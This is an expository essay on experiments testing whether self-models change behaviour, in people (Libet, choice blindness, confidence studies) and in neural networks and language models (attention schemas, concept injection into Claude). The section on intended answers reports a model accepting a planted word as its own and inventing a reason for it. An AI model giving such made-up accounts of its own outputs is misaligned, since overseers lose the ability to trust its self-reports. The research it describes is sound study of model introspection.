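An engineer can test whether the answer-or-ask program uses its record by changing the figure in it. Psychologists can do something similar with a person by misleading her about herself and watching what she does next. An ideal experiment would change what she believes about herself without changing her abilities, her task or anything else. Few experiments come close, and the ones people most often cite against self-awareness were not designed to do this.

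### When people become aware of deciding

In 1983, Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked volunteers to flex a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it, while watching a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. After each movement, the volunteers reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Scalp electrodes recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes voluntary movements. When volunteers had not planned ahead, the build-up began on average about 550 milliseconds before the movement, while the reported urge came only about 200 milliseconds before it. The brain seemed to have begun preparing the movement about a third of a second before the person was aware of the urge to move.

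Even if all the timings are right, they don't show that awareness comes too late to cause anything, as many readers concluded. The urge still came before the movement, so it could be one of the steps by which the readiness potential leads to the movement. Libet himself thought that people had time to veto the movement. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias (2002), in *When consciousness matters*, adds that anyone who rejects dualism should expect some brain activity to come before awareness. He also points out that the volunteers had earlier made a conscious decision to follow the instructions, and Libet's results do not suggest that this decision had no effect. The timing of the urge is doubtful too. When Nahmias asks people to lift a finger spontaneously, some feel themselves start the movement, some feel an urge come upon them, and some feel the desire only after the finger has moved.

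In 2012, Aaron Schurger and colleagues questioned whether the readiness potential is a sign of a decision at all. In their model, a level of brain activity, x, wanders up and down, and the person moves when it reaches a threshold. Over each short stretch of time Δt,

change in x = (I − kx)Δt + random noise.

Here I is a weak, steady push from the instruction to move at some point, and kx is a leak that grows as x rises. Without noise, x would level off at I/k, which is below the threshold, and the person would never move. She moves when the noise happens to carry x over the threshold.

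The smooth build-up then comes from how researchers average their recordings. They line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity at each point before it. Every recording ends with x at the threshold, and x was usually fairly high just before, so the average rises. Similarly, the average temperature rises over the days before a record hot day, although the weather could still have turned cool.

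Schurger and colleagues tested this by playing a click at random while people were waiting to move, and asking them to respond to it at once. The model predicts quick responses when x is already high. The quickest responses did follow a slow build-up, although nobody could have been preparing for the click. On this view, the brain commits to a movement about 150 milliseconds before it happens, which is close to when people report the urge. This removes one reason for thinking that the brain decides first and the person finds out later, but it doesn't show that finding out makes any difference.

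Libet's task is poorly suited to showing whether self-monitoring affects decisions, because the volunteers had no reason to prefer one moment to another, and knowing something about themselves would not have helped them choose. Andersen (2009) argues in *The Causal Structure of Conscious Agency* that the late timing of conscious will matters only if it is a brief, separate act just before the body moves. But a woman who writes down names because she forgets them may have decided to do so weeks earlier.

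### Mistakes about what one did and why

Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley (1999) had two people use one computer mouse together to move a cursor over pictures of small objects, stopping about every 30 seconds. One of the two was secretly working for the experimenters and sometimes forced the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. The other heard the word "swan" through headphones. Participants were more inclined to say they had meant to stop there if they heard the word one or five seconds before the stop than if they heard it 30 seconds before or one second after.

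Wegner concluded that people infer, rather than directly perceive, that they caused an action. They make this inference when a thought comes shortly before the action, matches it and seems to be its only likely cause. People can also cause an action without realizing it. In the nineteenth century, people at seances sat with their hands on a table and were sure that spirits were moving it. The physicist Michael Faraday put devices that measured force between their hands and the table, and found that their hands were pushing it.

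In *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002), Wegner used such cases to argue that conscious will is an illusion. Nahmias replies that this claim could mean several things. One is that no non-physical mind moves the body, which most psychologists and philosophers already believe and Wegner's experiments don't address. Another is that conscious states never cause anything, but Wegner can't quite mean that, since he says the feeling of will helps people remember what they have done and judge their responsibility for it.

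Nahmias thinks Wegner's real claim is about how the brain is organised. One system produces actions, and a separate system produces the intentions and feelings of will that come just before the actions. The second system interprets what the first is doing but has no influence on it. Nahmias calls this modular epiphenomenalism. A physicalist could accept or reject it, so evidence against a soul doesn't support it.

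Nahmias finds the evidence for modular epiphenomenalism weak because it consists mostly of exceptional cases, in which intentions and actions occur without each other. People sometimes wake before the alarm rings and sometimes sleep through it, but on other mornings the alarm wakes them. Similarly, intentions may usually cause actions despite these exceptions. Wegner suggested that automatic actions, like pushing the table, show how all actions come about once we take away the illusion of conscious will. Nahmias answers that automatic actions may be unusual because they bypass conscious intention.

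Andersen uses research on automatic behaviour to support the opposite conclusion to Wegner's. To find out whether awareness has effects, we need to compare what people do with and without it, and automatic behaviour shows what they do without it. She concludes that it matters whether people are aware of their goal, of the relevant facts around them and of carrying out the action. She also distinguishes awareness of acting from the role awareness plays in acting. The swan experiment measured only awareness of acting. It changed what participants believed about their part in stopping the cursor, but did not test whether this belief affected what they did next.

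People also make mistakes about their reasons. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost all denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson thought people often explain their own choices as an onlooker would, by guessing what usually leads someone to make such a choice.

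This experiment is good evidence that people's models of their own reasons can be wrong. But the shoppers explained their choices after making them, so the experiment could not show whether such explanations affect behaviour. A shopper who wrongly believes she chose for quality may pay more for stockings next time, but researchers would have to track her next purchase to find out.

### Confidence and the decision to look again

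People who are unsure of an answer often look for more information before they commit to it. This could be because they monitor themselves, but it could also be because hard questions make them unsure and independently make them want more information. Researchers therefore need to change people's confidence without changing how often they are right.

*The Impact of Evidence Reliability on Sensitivity and Bias in Decision Confidence* describes a task in which people see eight coloured shapes and judge whether the average colour is more red or more blue. Experimenters can make this harder by choosing similar purples close to the boundary between red and blue, or by mixing reds, blues and purples. Desender, Boldt and Yeung (2018), in *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making*, matched the two kinds of display so that people got them right equally often. People were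 still less confident about the mixed colours. When 20 people could get more information before answering, they did so more often for the mixed colours. A preregistered replication with 50 people gave the same result.

In a later version of the task, a right answer earned 5 points, a wrong answer lost 5, and a second look at an easier display cost 1. If a second look would raise someone's chance of being right from p to q, she gains

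10(q − p) − 1

points on average by taking it. It is worth the cost only if it improves her chance by more than ten percentage points, so she needs some estimate of how likely she is to be right already. The answer-or-ask program uses its record for the same purpose.

However, the experimenters changed the colours, not what people believed about themselves, so something other than low confidence may explain at least part of why people wanted a second look at mixed colours. The later version, reported in *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* (Desender, Murphy and colleagues, 2019), makes this worry more serious. Its 15 participants again asked for a second look more often with the mixed colours but were not measurably less confident about them, though a sample this small could easily miss a real difference.

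The same experiment does link confidence to second looks in other ways. Average confidence helped predict how often people looked again, even after the researchers allowed for the colours, accuracy and speed. The researchers also trained a computer to tell high from low confidence using electrical activity from the scalp, on trials where nobody could ask for a second look. From about 350 milliseconds after the first answer, the same activity predicted better than chance when people would look again on other trials. This suggests that confidence and looking again share something in the brain, but both could be effects of an earlier process.

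People's confidence seems to influence their decisions even when it is a poor indicator of whether they are right. *Metacognition biases information seeking in assessing ambiguous news* found that people's confidence in judging whether ambiguous news was true did not reliably predict their accuracy. According to *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a 2025 review, French participants in a study of this kind were still more willing to pay a small fee for information about a headline when they felt less sure. Their desire for information tracked their confidence rather than their accuracy. But the study did not manipulate confidence, and doubtful people may simply have been more curious about those headlines.

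*Motor precision shapes information seeking in perceptual decisions* (Loretani, Bédé and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied how people gave their answer but not the picture they judged. Twenty-four people judged whether a faint striped patch was vertical or horizontal, then clicked inside either a large circle or a small one, which required a more precise movement. An earlier study had found that more demanding movements made people more confident without making them more accurate. In this experiment, people asked to see the patch again about 53% of the time after clicking in the large circle and 46% of the time after the small one, adjusted for how long the movement took. Accuracy was similar overall, but lower for small circles in one of the three positions on the screen.

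People may have mistaken the effort of the movement for a sign that they had seen the patch well. But Loretani and colleagues did not measure confidence, and a fiddly movement might make people less inclined to look again for some other reason. Their result is consistent with the idea that a misleading cue about oneself can change what one does, but it does not establish it.

Van Marcke et al. (2024), in *Manipulating Prior Beliefs Causally Induces Under- and Overconfidence*, changed people's beliefs about their own ability much more directly. People practised three simple visual tasks and, every 24 trials, got a score that supposedly compared them with earlier participants. The scores were actually random numbers from a preset range, mostly between 70% and 95% on one task and mostly between 5% and 30% on another. People then did each task without feedback and rated their confidence in every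 answer from 1 to 6.

The 48 people in the analysis gave an average rating of 4.79 on the task they believed they were good at, 4.64 on the one they believed they were average at, and 4.41 on the one they believed they were bad at. Their accuracy did not detectably differ across the three tasks. The differences in ratings shrank a little over the 216 test trials but did not disappear.

Van Marcke et al. explain this with a model in which people combine what they see with what they believe about their ability. In simplified form,

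confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−sE)),

where E is the evidence for the answer they chose and s is how good they think they are at picking up such evidence. Suppose E is 1. Someone with s = 2 will be 88% confident, and someone with s = 0.5 will be only 62% confident, although they have seen the same thing and given the same answer.

In a second experiment, the feedback was honest, but each person practised on only easy, only average or only difficult trials. Those who had practised on difficult trials were again less confident afterwards but no less accurate. This is weaker evidence about self-belief, because they may have concluded that the task was hard rather than that they were bad at it. The false scores in the first experiment compared people with one another, so they were more clearly about each person's ability.

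This is close to the ideal experiment, but the researchers measured only confidence ratings. The next step would be to give people false scores and then offer them a second look. *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing* noted in 2024 that little direct evidence showed how distorted confidence affects the search for information. A 2026 study, *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, found that people given a little information about a diagnosis asked for more less often than people given none. Because the researchers changed what people knew about the diseases, the result can't separate the effect of overconfidence from the effect of knowledge.

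### Reflecting on how one decides

Researchers can also ask people to examine how they make decisions. *Systematic metacognitive reflection helps people discover far-sighted decision strategies* (Becker, Wirzberger and colleagues, 2023) used a game in which players move a spider through a web and collect the reward or loss at each of five steps. The amounts are hidden, but before moving, players can click to reveal any of them for $1 of game money each. Their clicks therefore show how they are planning.

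The amounts average zero, but they vary far more at the end of the web than near the start. Their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is $1 at the first step and $32 at the last. If a player reveals two amounts at the same step and heads for the better one, it is worth about 0.56 times the standard deviation on average. That is $18 at the last step but only 56 cents at the first, which is less than the $2 she paid to reveal the two amounts. A good player therefore starts planning from the end.

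The analysis covered 257 people, who each played 21 rounds. After every third round except the last, 128 of them saw a summary of their scores and answered questions about their planning, such as where they had clicked, how well their strategy was working and what they would do next. Another 65 saw the same summary but answered questions about things like their favourite food, and 64 had no questions. The people who reflected on their planning discovered far-sighted strategies faster, and reflection especially helped those who had planned poorly at first.

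The questions about food are a useful control because they rule out the break and the score summary as explanations. But besides informing people about themselves, the reflection questions asked for a lesson and a definite plan. They also drew attention to the clicks, which someone might think about usefully without thinking about herself. So the experiment shows that self-monitoring combined with these other elements changes how people decide, but we can't tell how much of the change came from the self-monitoring.

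### Believing that one chose something else

The Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall found a way to give people false beliefs about their own choices. In a 2005 experiment with colleagues, they showed people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on some trials they used a card trick to hand over the rejected one. People missed most of these swaps and explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

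The man's explanation is wrong in the same way as the shoppers' explanations of their stockings. But in a later study (2014), Johansson, Hall and colleagues also asked people to choose again between the same faces. People were more likely to pick a face they had originally rejected if the researchers had led them to believe they had chosen it. So the false belief seems to have affected their second choice.

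A false belief helps separate the effect of what people believe about themselves from the effect of what they already prefer. Suppose a woman prefers face A, chooses it, remembers choosing it and later chooses it again. Her memory may have influenced the second choice, but her preference for A could explain both the memory and the second choice. The memory might then have had no effect, like the steam whistle in Huxley's analogy. Now suppose she prefers A and chooses it, but a trick makes her believe she chose B, and she later chooses B. Her original preference would have led her back to A, so her second choice matched her false belief about herself rather than that preference.

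The same reasoning applies to a petrol gauge. If a driver stops for petrol when the tank is nearly empty and the gauge reads "empty", we can't tell whether the gauge influenced her, since the engine may have begun to splutter. If someone rigs the gauge to read "empty" and she stops with a full tank, the gauge made her stop.

The card trick changes what people believe they chose, but it also makes them look at the rejected face again and think of good things to say about it. This could make them like the face more even if they knew they had rejected it. A stricter test would have a comparison group praise a rejected face without believing they had chosen it. People may also be most likely to miss a swap when they hardly care which face they get, and they would often change their minds about such faces anyway. Researchers who looked only at missed swaps would then overestimate the effect.

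Thomas Strandberg, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used the method on political opinions. They secretly reversed some of the answers that 140 people had given to a survey, and people corrected only about half of the changes. One group just confirmed the answers, while another also gave arguments for them. Both groups' opinions shifted towards the false answers, and the shift lasted at least a week. It was considerably larger in the group that gave arguments. A second experiment with 232 people had the same results.

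People who argued shifted more than people who only confirmed the answers, which suggests that much of the shift came from finding reasons. But those who only confirmed the answers shifted too, though they may have thought of reasons silently. Some of them may also have wanted to look consistent. This would change our account of how the belief affected them, but the belief would still have affected them, because someone who tries to be consistent with what she thinks she said is acting on a belief about herself.

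### Feelings, brains and accuracy

All these experiments are about functional awareness. People who felt unsure also had information that they might be wrong, and no experiment separated the feeling from the information. Researchers also cannot change a person's belief without changing the person's brain, so Kim's exclusion argument applies to these beliefs as much as to any others.

The experiments also give no reason to think that a self-model that affects decisions is a good one. Suppose a woman playing the coloured-shapes game has a 60% chance of being right, and a second look would raise it to 80%. Looking again would gain her 10 × 0.2 − 1 = 1 point on average. But flattering scores have led her to believe that her chance is already 95%. She thinks a second look could add at most five percentage points, which would be worth half a point, less than the one point deducted for looking.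 She therefore turns it down, and her mistaken belief about herself leaves her worse off on average.

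## Experiments on artificial networks that represent themselves

When psychologists give someone false scores, they change what she believes about her ability. They may also change her mood or effort, and they can't rerun the same trial without the scores. Researchers can rerun a trial with an artificial neural network, which consists of many simple, connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections. When the network runs, each unit has an activation, a number that affects the units it connects to. A researcher can change some activations in one copy of a trained network, leave another copy alone and give both the same input.

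Nobody chooses where a trained network stores what it learns, so it is harder to know which activations to change. Researchers deal with this by giving the network a self-model in a known place or by looking for patterns in its activations.

Researchers have used words like "self-modelling" and "introspection" for three different findings: that a network's reports about itself track its internal state, that its self-model changes its behaviour, and that learning a self-model changes the rest of the network. One of these can be true without another, as with a food diary. A woman may keep an accurate diary but never act on it. She may skip dinner because of what the diary says, even if the entries are wrong. Or she may start eating the same sandwich every day because it is easy to write down, even if she never reads the diary.

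### An agent that can see where its attention is

The clearest evidence that a self-model changes behaviour comes from small networks that play a ball game. *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent* (Wilterson and Graziano, 2021) used one to test Graziano's theory that the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of that attention, much as it controls the limbs using a model of the body.

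In the game, a ball falls down a grid of 10 × 10 pixels in ten steps, and the network moves a paddle to catch it. Noise turns about half of the pixels black at every step, so the ball, a single black pixel, is hard to find. The network can also move its attention, a 3 × 3 window with no noise inside it. A second grid, the network's self-model, shows it where the window is but nothing about the ball.

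The network gains half a point for each step on which the ball is in the window and loses half a point for each step on which it isn't. If the ball is in the window for n steps, the score is

0.5n − 0.5(10 − n) = n − 5.

After 150,000 practice games, five networks averaged about 3.5 points, so the ball was in the window on about 8.5 of the ten steps. They did much worse when the researchers blanked out the second grid. Networks that practised with a blank second grid from the start reached only about 0.4 points, with the ball in the window on about 5.4 steps.

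The first grid also showed where the window was, as the only patch without noise. In principle, the network could have located the window without the second grid, so it was not obvious that it would play worse without it. Wilterson and Graziano admit that a larger network, or one with more practice, might have located the window from the first grid alone.

Their experiment doesn't show that a network would form such a model by itself, because they wired the second grid to be correct. Blanking the grid also put the network in a situation it hadn't been trained on, which could have upset its play for other reasons. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, addressed both problems. Their second grid held a black square that the network could move separately from the window. By the end of training, the square carried information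 about the window. A separate network could work out the window's exact position from the square 61% of the time, compared with 40% if the square moved at random and 1.6% by guessing. When the researchers made the square move at random, the tracking score fell from 3.74 to 0.93, out of a possible 4.

The square gave only hints about where the window was, but a network with an exact copy did no better. The hints helped most when noise made the window hard to find. When every pixel outside the window was black, the window was obvious, and moving the square at random hardly mattered. So a self-model may have little effect when the system can easily get the same information elsewhere.

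However, the square may not have been purely a self-model. Piefke and colleagues had removed the original network's memory of earlier steps, so their network could have used the square as a form of memory instead. When the network was tracking well, the ball was nearly always inside the window, so anything that marked the window's position also roughly marked the ball's.

Self-models of the body seem to help robots too. In *On the Origins of Self-Modeling*, Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022) found that a robot benefited more when it had more independent ways of moving, and that the number of independent ways it could move accounted for about 90% of the variation in the benefit.

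### Networks that become simpler by predicting themselves

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, studied how learning a self-model changes the network that learns it. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits, small colour photographs or film reviews, and gave some of them the extra task of predicting their own activations. If a is an activation and â is the network's prediction of it, training tries to reduce

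classification error + w × the average of (â − a)²,

where w sets how much the extra task counts. A weather forecaster can reduce her errors only by forecasting better, because she can't change the weather. But training can also change the activations that the network has to predict. Suppose an activation is 0 for half of the images and 4 for the rest, and the network always predicts 2. The squared error is then 4. If training shrinks the activation to 0 or 2 and the prediction to 1, the squared error falls to 1, though the network is no better at telling which value will come up.

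Networks with the extra task were simpler on both of the researchers' measures. The connections in their final layer varied less in strength, and they had fewer effective parameters, a rough measure of how much of its capacity a network uses. Their accuracy usually stayed about the same or dropped slightly, although it rose a little for film reviews. When w was very high, the smallest digit networks failed to learn their main task.

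This case resembles that of the woman who eats sandwiches for the sake of her diary. The networks never used their self-predictions to classify anything, and Premakumar and colleagues removed the part that made the predictions before measuring how simple the rest was. Altering the predictions in a finished network would not have changed its classifications, so Koch would call this a self-model without influence.

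Self-prediction itself may not be what made the networks simpler. The comparison networks had no extra task, and a different extra task might have had the same effect. In the digit networks, the activations to be predicted also fed directly into the layer that predicted them, so this layer could in principle have just copied them.

If a network makes itself more predictable, other networks may find it easier to read. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this with a design from *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (2023), which had found that agents with a model of their own attention did best at cooperative tasks. Attention here means giving some parts of an image more influence than others. One network, the sender, classified images. Another, the receiver, learned to tell records of the sender's attention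 from scrambled versions, which it could do half the time by guessing. Its accuracy depended on which of the two had a model of its own attention:

| | Receiver with self-model | Receiver without |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with self-model | 80.87% | 70.61% |
| Sender without | 54.58% | 52.78% |

A self-model in the sender made much more difference than one in the receiver. It did not measurably improve the networks' image classification. In another test, pairs of networks coloured a picture together and lost points if they chose the same pixels. Pairs in which both networks had self-models averaged 2.04, and pairs in which neither had one averaged 1.76.

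However, the networks with self-models also had a component that switched off some of their attention completely. This made their attention records sparser, and a sparse record may be easier to tell from a scrambled one, whether or not the sender had learned to predict itself. Farrell and colleagues checked that the extra components didn't help with learning to classify new images, but this doesn't rule out sparsity as a simpler explanation.

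In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026), the network has to predict how changing part of its structure would affect its functioning. This would be more useful for self-control than predicting its present activations, because a system choosing how to change itself needs to predict what each change would do.

### Using an action without keeping a record of it

*From Prediction to Self* (Ye, 2026) investigates how a network learns to separate the changes it causes from those it doesn't. The network predicts four fluctuating signals, and its own actions shift one of them. In a comparison network, Ye replaced these actions with random noise that had similar statistical properties but did not depend on the network's state. When Ye disconnected the actions from the signal, the first network recovered to 74.8% of its normal prediction accuracy and the comparison network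 to 57.2%. This suggests that the first network had learned to treat its own contribution separately.

Ye also measured how much knowing the network's own current action improves prediction. A predictor that received a copy of the action had about 81% less error than one that did not.

Yet the network kept hardly any record of having acted. Ye trained a simple detector to read from the network's internal state whether it had acted within the last 50 steps. The detector caught only 12.3% of these cases, even though training had pushed the network to store this information. Ye then gave the network a fading trace of its actions as an extra input:

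new trace = 0.95 × old trace + 0.05 × size of the current action.

The detector now caught 56.5%. This is not very surprising, since the trace nearly gave the network the answer. Even 50 steps after the last action, about 8% of the trace is left.

It is more interesting that the trace did not improve prediction. Knowing the current action reduced the error by 80.7% with the trace and 81.1% without it. So information about a system's own actions can affect what it does without leaving a record that an observer can read, and a readable record can exist without improving performance. (The detector belonged to Ye, so even the readable record was not a report by the network.)

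In another experiment, Ye trained both kinds of network to represent whether they were currently acting, then removed the training signal. A detector could still read this from the first network with 94.9% accuracy, but its accuracy on the comparison network fell to 53.9%, close to chance. Ye concludes that networks keep representations of themselves only when those representations are useful for prediction. But Ye had frozen all the connections by then, so usefulness could only have shaped them before that. Most of these figures come from a single run, so others need to repeat the experiments before the figures can be relied on.

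### Planting a concept in a language model

A language model can answer questions about itself in words, so its reports are easy to collect. They are hard to interpret because the model has learned from huge amounts of text in which people describe their thoughts, and it can produce a plausible description of itself without examining its own processing. People do this too, as the shoppers did when they explained their choice of stockings.

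Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether the reports track anything real by planting concepts in Claude, a family of language models from the AI company Anthropic, where he works. The main test goes as follows:

1. Record the model's activations when a user asks it to talk about a word, such as "dust".
2. Subtract its average activations for other words, which leaves a pattern for "dust".
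3. Tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
4. Add the pattern for "dust" to its activations while it answers.

An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept and reported an injected thought before mentioning that concept. The last condition excluded answers in which a model wrote "dust" and then inferred from its own writing that something was wrong.

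Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey planted the concept at the best strength and place in the network. In 100 trials without a planted concept, it never reported one. That would be unlikely if its true rate of false alarms were above 3%, so false alarms can't explain the 20%. Guesses based on human text can't explain it either, because nothing in the text the model reads reveals which word Lindsey planted.

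To test whether the planted pattern instead made the model more likely to answer "yes" to anything, Lindsey planted concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no". It did not say "yes" any more often. He also tested whether the pattern made the model more likely to write about dust, which it could do by reporting an injected thought. He told the model to write about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It could then mention dust without reporting an injected thought, but it still reported the planted concept on 18% of 50 trials.

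The main weakness is that the model fails on about four trials out of five. In some of these failures, the concept still affects the answer. With "ocean" planted, one answer contained a denial of any injected thought, followed by "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The success rate depends on the question. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. Models without the later training that turns them into assistants did no better than chance. Lindsey ran these tests before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better or worse.

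Planted patterns are also unlike anything that happens in normal use, so Claude may have a crude way to detect unusual activations without being able to monitor its ordinary ones. There is slight evidence for this. High-strength random patterns, which stand for no known concept, led the model to report an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials. Crude detection would not explain how the model names the right concept, but the naming could depend on a separate process.

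*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar test, in which the researcher tells the model that half the trials have no injection. It grades detecting a thought separately from identifying it, which should help tell these explanations apart.

Lindsey changed Claude's internal state and showed that its reports sometimes depend on that state. But he didn't change Claude's representation of the state, which he says he did not directly identify. So his experiment doesn't show whether a self-model affects what Claude does.

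### Whether an answer was intended

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to showing how information about an earlier state can be useful. He asked Claude for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, then replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that word, Claude usually replied that it was an accident.

Lindsey repeated the test after planting the pattern for "bread" in the model's activations for the original sentence. Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it, much as people in the choice-blindness experiments defended choices they had not made. Planting a different word did not have this effect, and neither did planting "bread" only after the replaced answer. So the model's judgement about its own output depended on its activations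 before that output.

However, these activations may not record an intention. The planted pattern may have made the sentence seem to be about bread, so "bread" looked like a reasonable answer when the model reconsidered it. The model could still copy out the sentence correctly, so Lindsey had not simply overwritten its text. But he accepts that the possible explanations range from the model working out again what it would have said to the model consulting an earlier plan.

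Lindsey also asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The pattern for "aquariums" was stronger than when he told them not to think about aquariums, though it was often above its normal level even when he told them not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as an instruction. This shows that instructions can change a model's internal state, but Lindsey notes that the model may not need to be aware of that state for this to happen.

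### When a model might be guessing from the examples

Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, used a method like neurofeedback, in which people learn to control their brain activity by watching a display of it. They chose a direction in the space of a model's activations, which is a weighted sum of those activations, and showed the model sentences with labels that depended on its own activations' score along that direction. The models learned to report and change these scores, but only for directions in a small part of the space.

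Lindsey objects that the models might have learned what the sentences had in common. If cheerful sentences score high and gloomy ones low, for example, a model can label a new sentence correctly by judging how cheerful it is, just as a person who had never seen the model's activations could. The same objection applies to control, since a model that plans to write something cheerful will raise its score as a by-product. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), success depends partly on whether the direction has a meaning people can recognise. This fits Lindsey's objection but doesn't prove it.

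Some reports are harder to explain in this way. Lindsey describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for the attributes of each option. The models could then state the weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices. They could not have learned these numbers from human text. Training had changed how the models chose, and their reports had changed to match, although the experiment doesn't show how the reports came about.

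In earlier work, Lindsey and colleagues found that a model seemed to use one mechanism to judge whether it knew about a person and another to recall facts about that person. A model may therefore answer correctly about its own knowledge without inspecting that knowledge.

Success at one kind of self-report also doesn't reliably predict success at others. *Metacognition in LLMs* cites evidence that the language model DeepSeek-R1 cannot accurately report the length of its own written reasoning, although this seems much easier than detecting a planted concept. The survey concludes that introspection in these models depends heavily on context, for reasons researchers don't yet fully understand.

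### Whether any of these networks feels anything

None of these experiments shows whether a network feels anything. Ye makes no claim about consciousness, and Lindsey leaves open whether Claude has any experience. Claude sometimes described a planted thought as vivid or intrusive, but Lindsey could check only whether it had detected the thought and named the right concept. The rest of its description may be embellishment, which a model could easily have learned from human writing.

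Wilterson and Graziano answer "yes and no" to the question of whether their ball-catching network is conscious. In their theory, the brain's model of attention leaves out the neurons and represents attention as something that moves around and takes hold of things. People who rely on this model come to believe they have a non-physical inner experience. The network has a very simple version of the same information, so they say it has a simple form of consciousness in that sense.

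Their answer assumes that consciousness is nothing more than this sort of information, which Block, for example, would deny. Planting the concept of pain in a language model would not settle the disagreement, because if the model then reported pain, we would know only that the planted pattern had affected its report.
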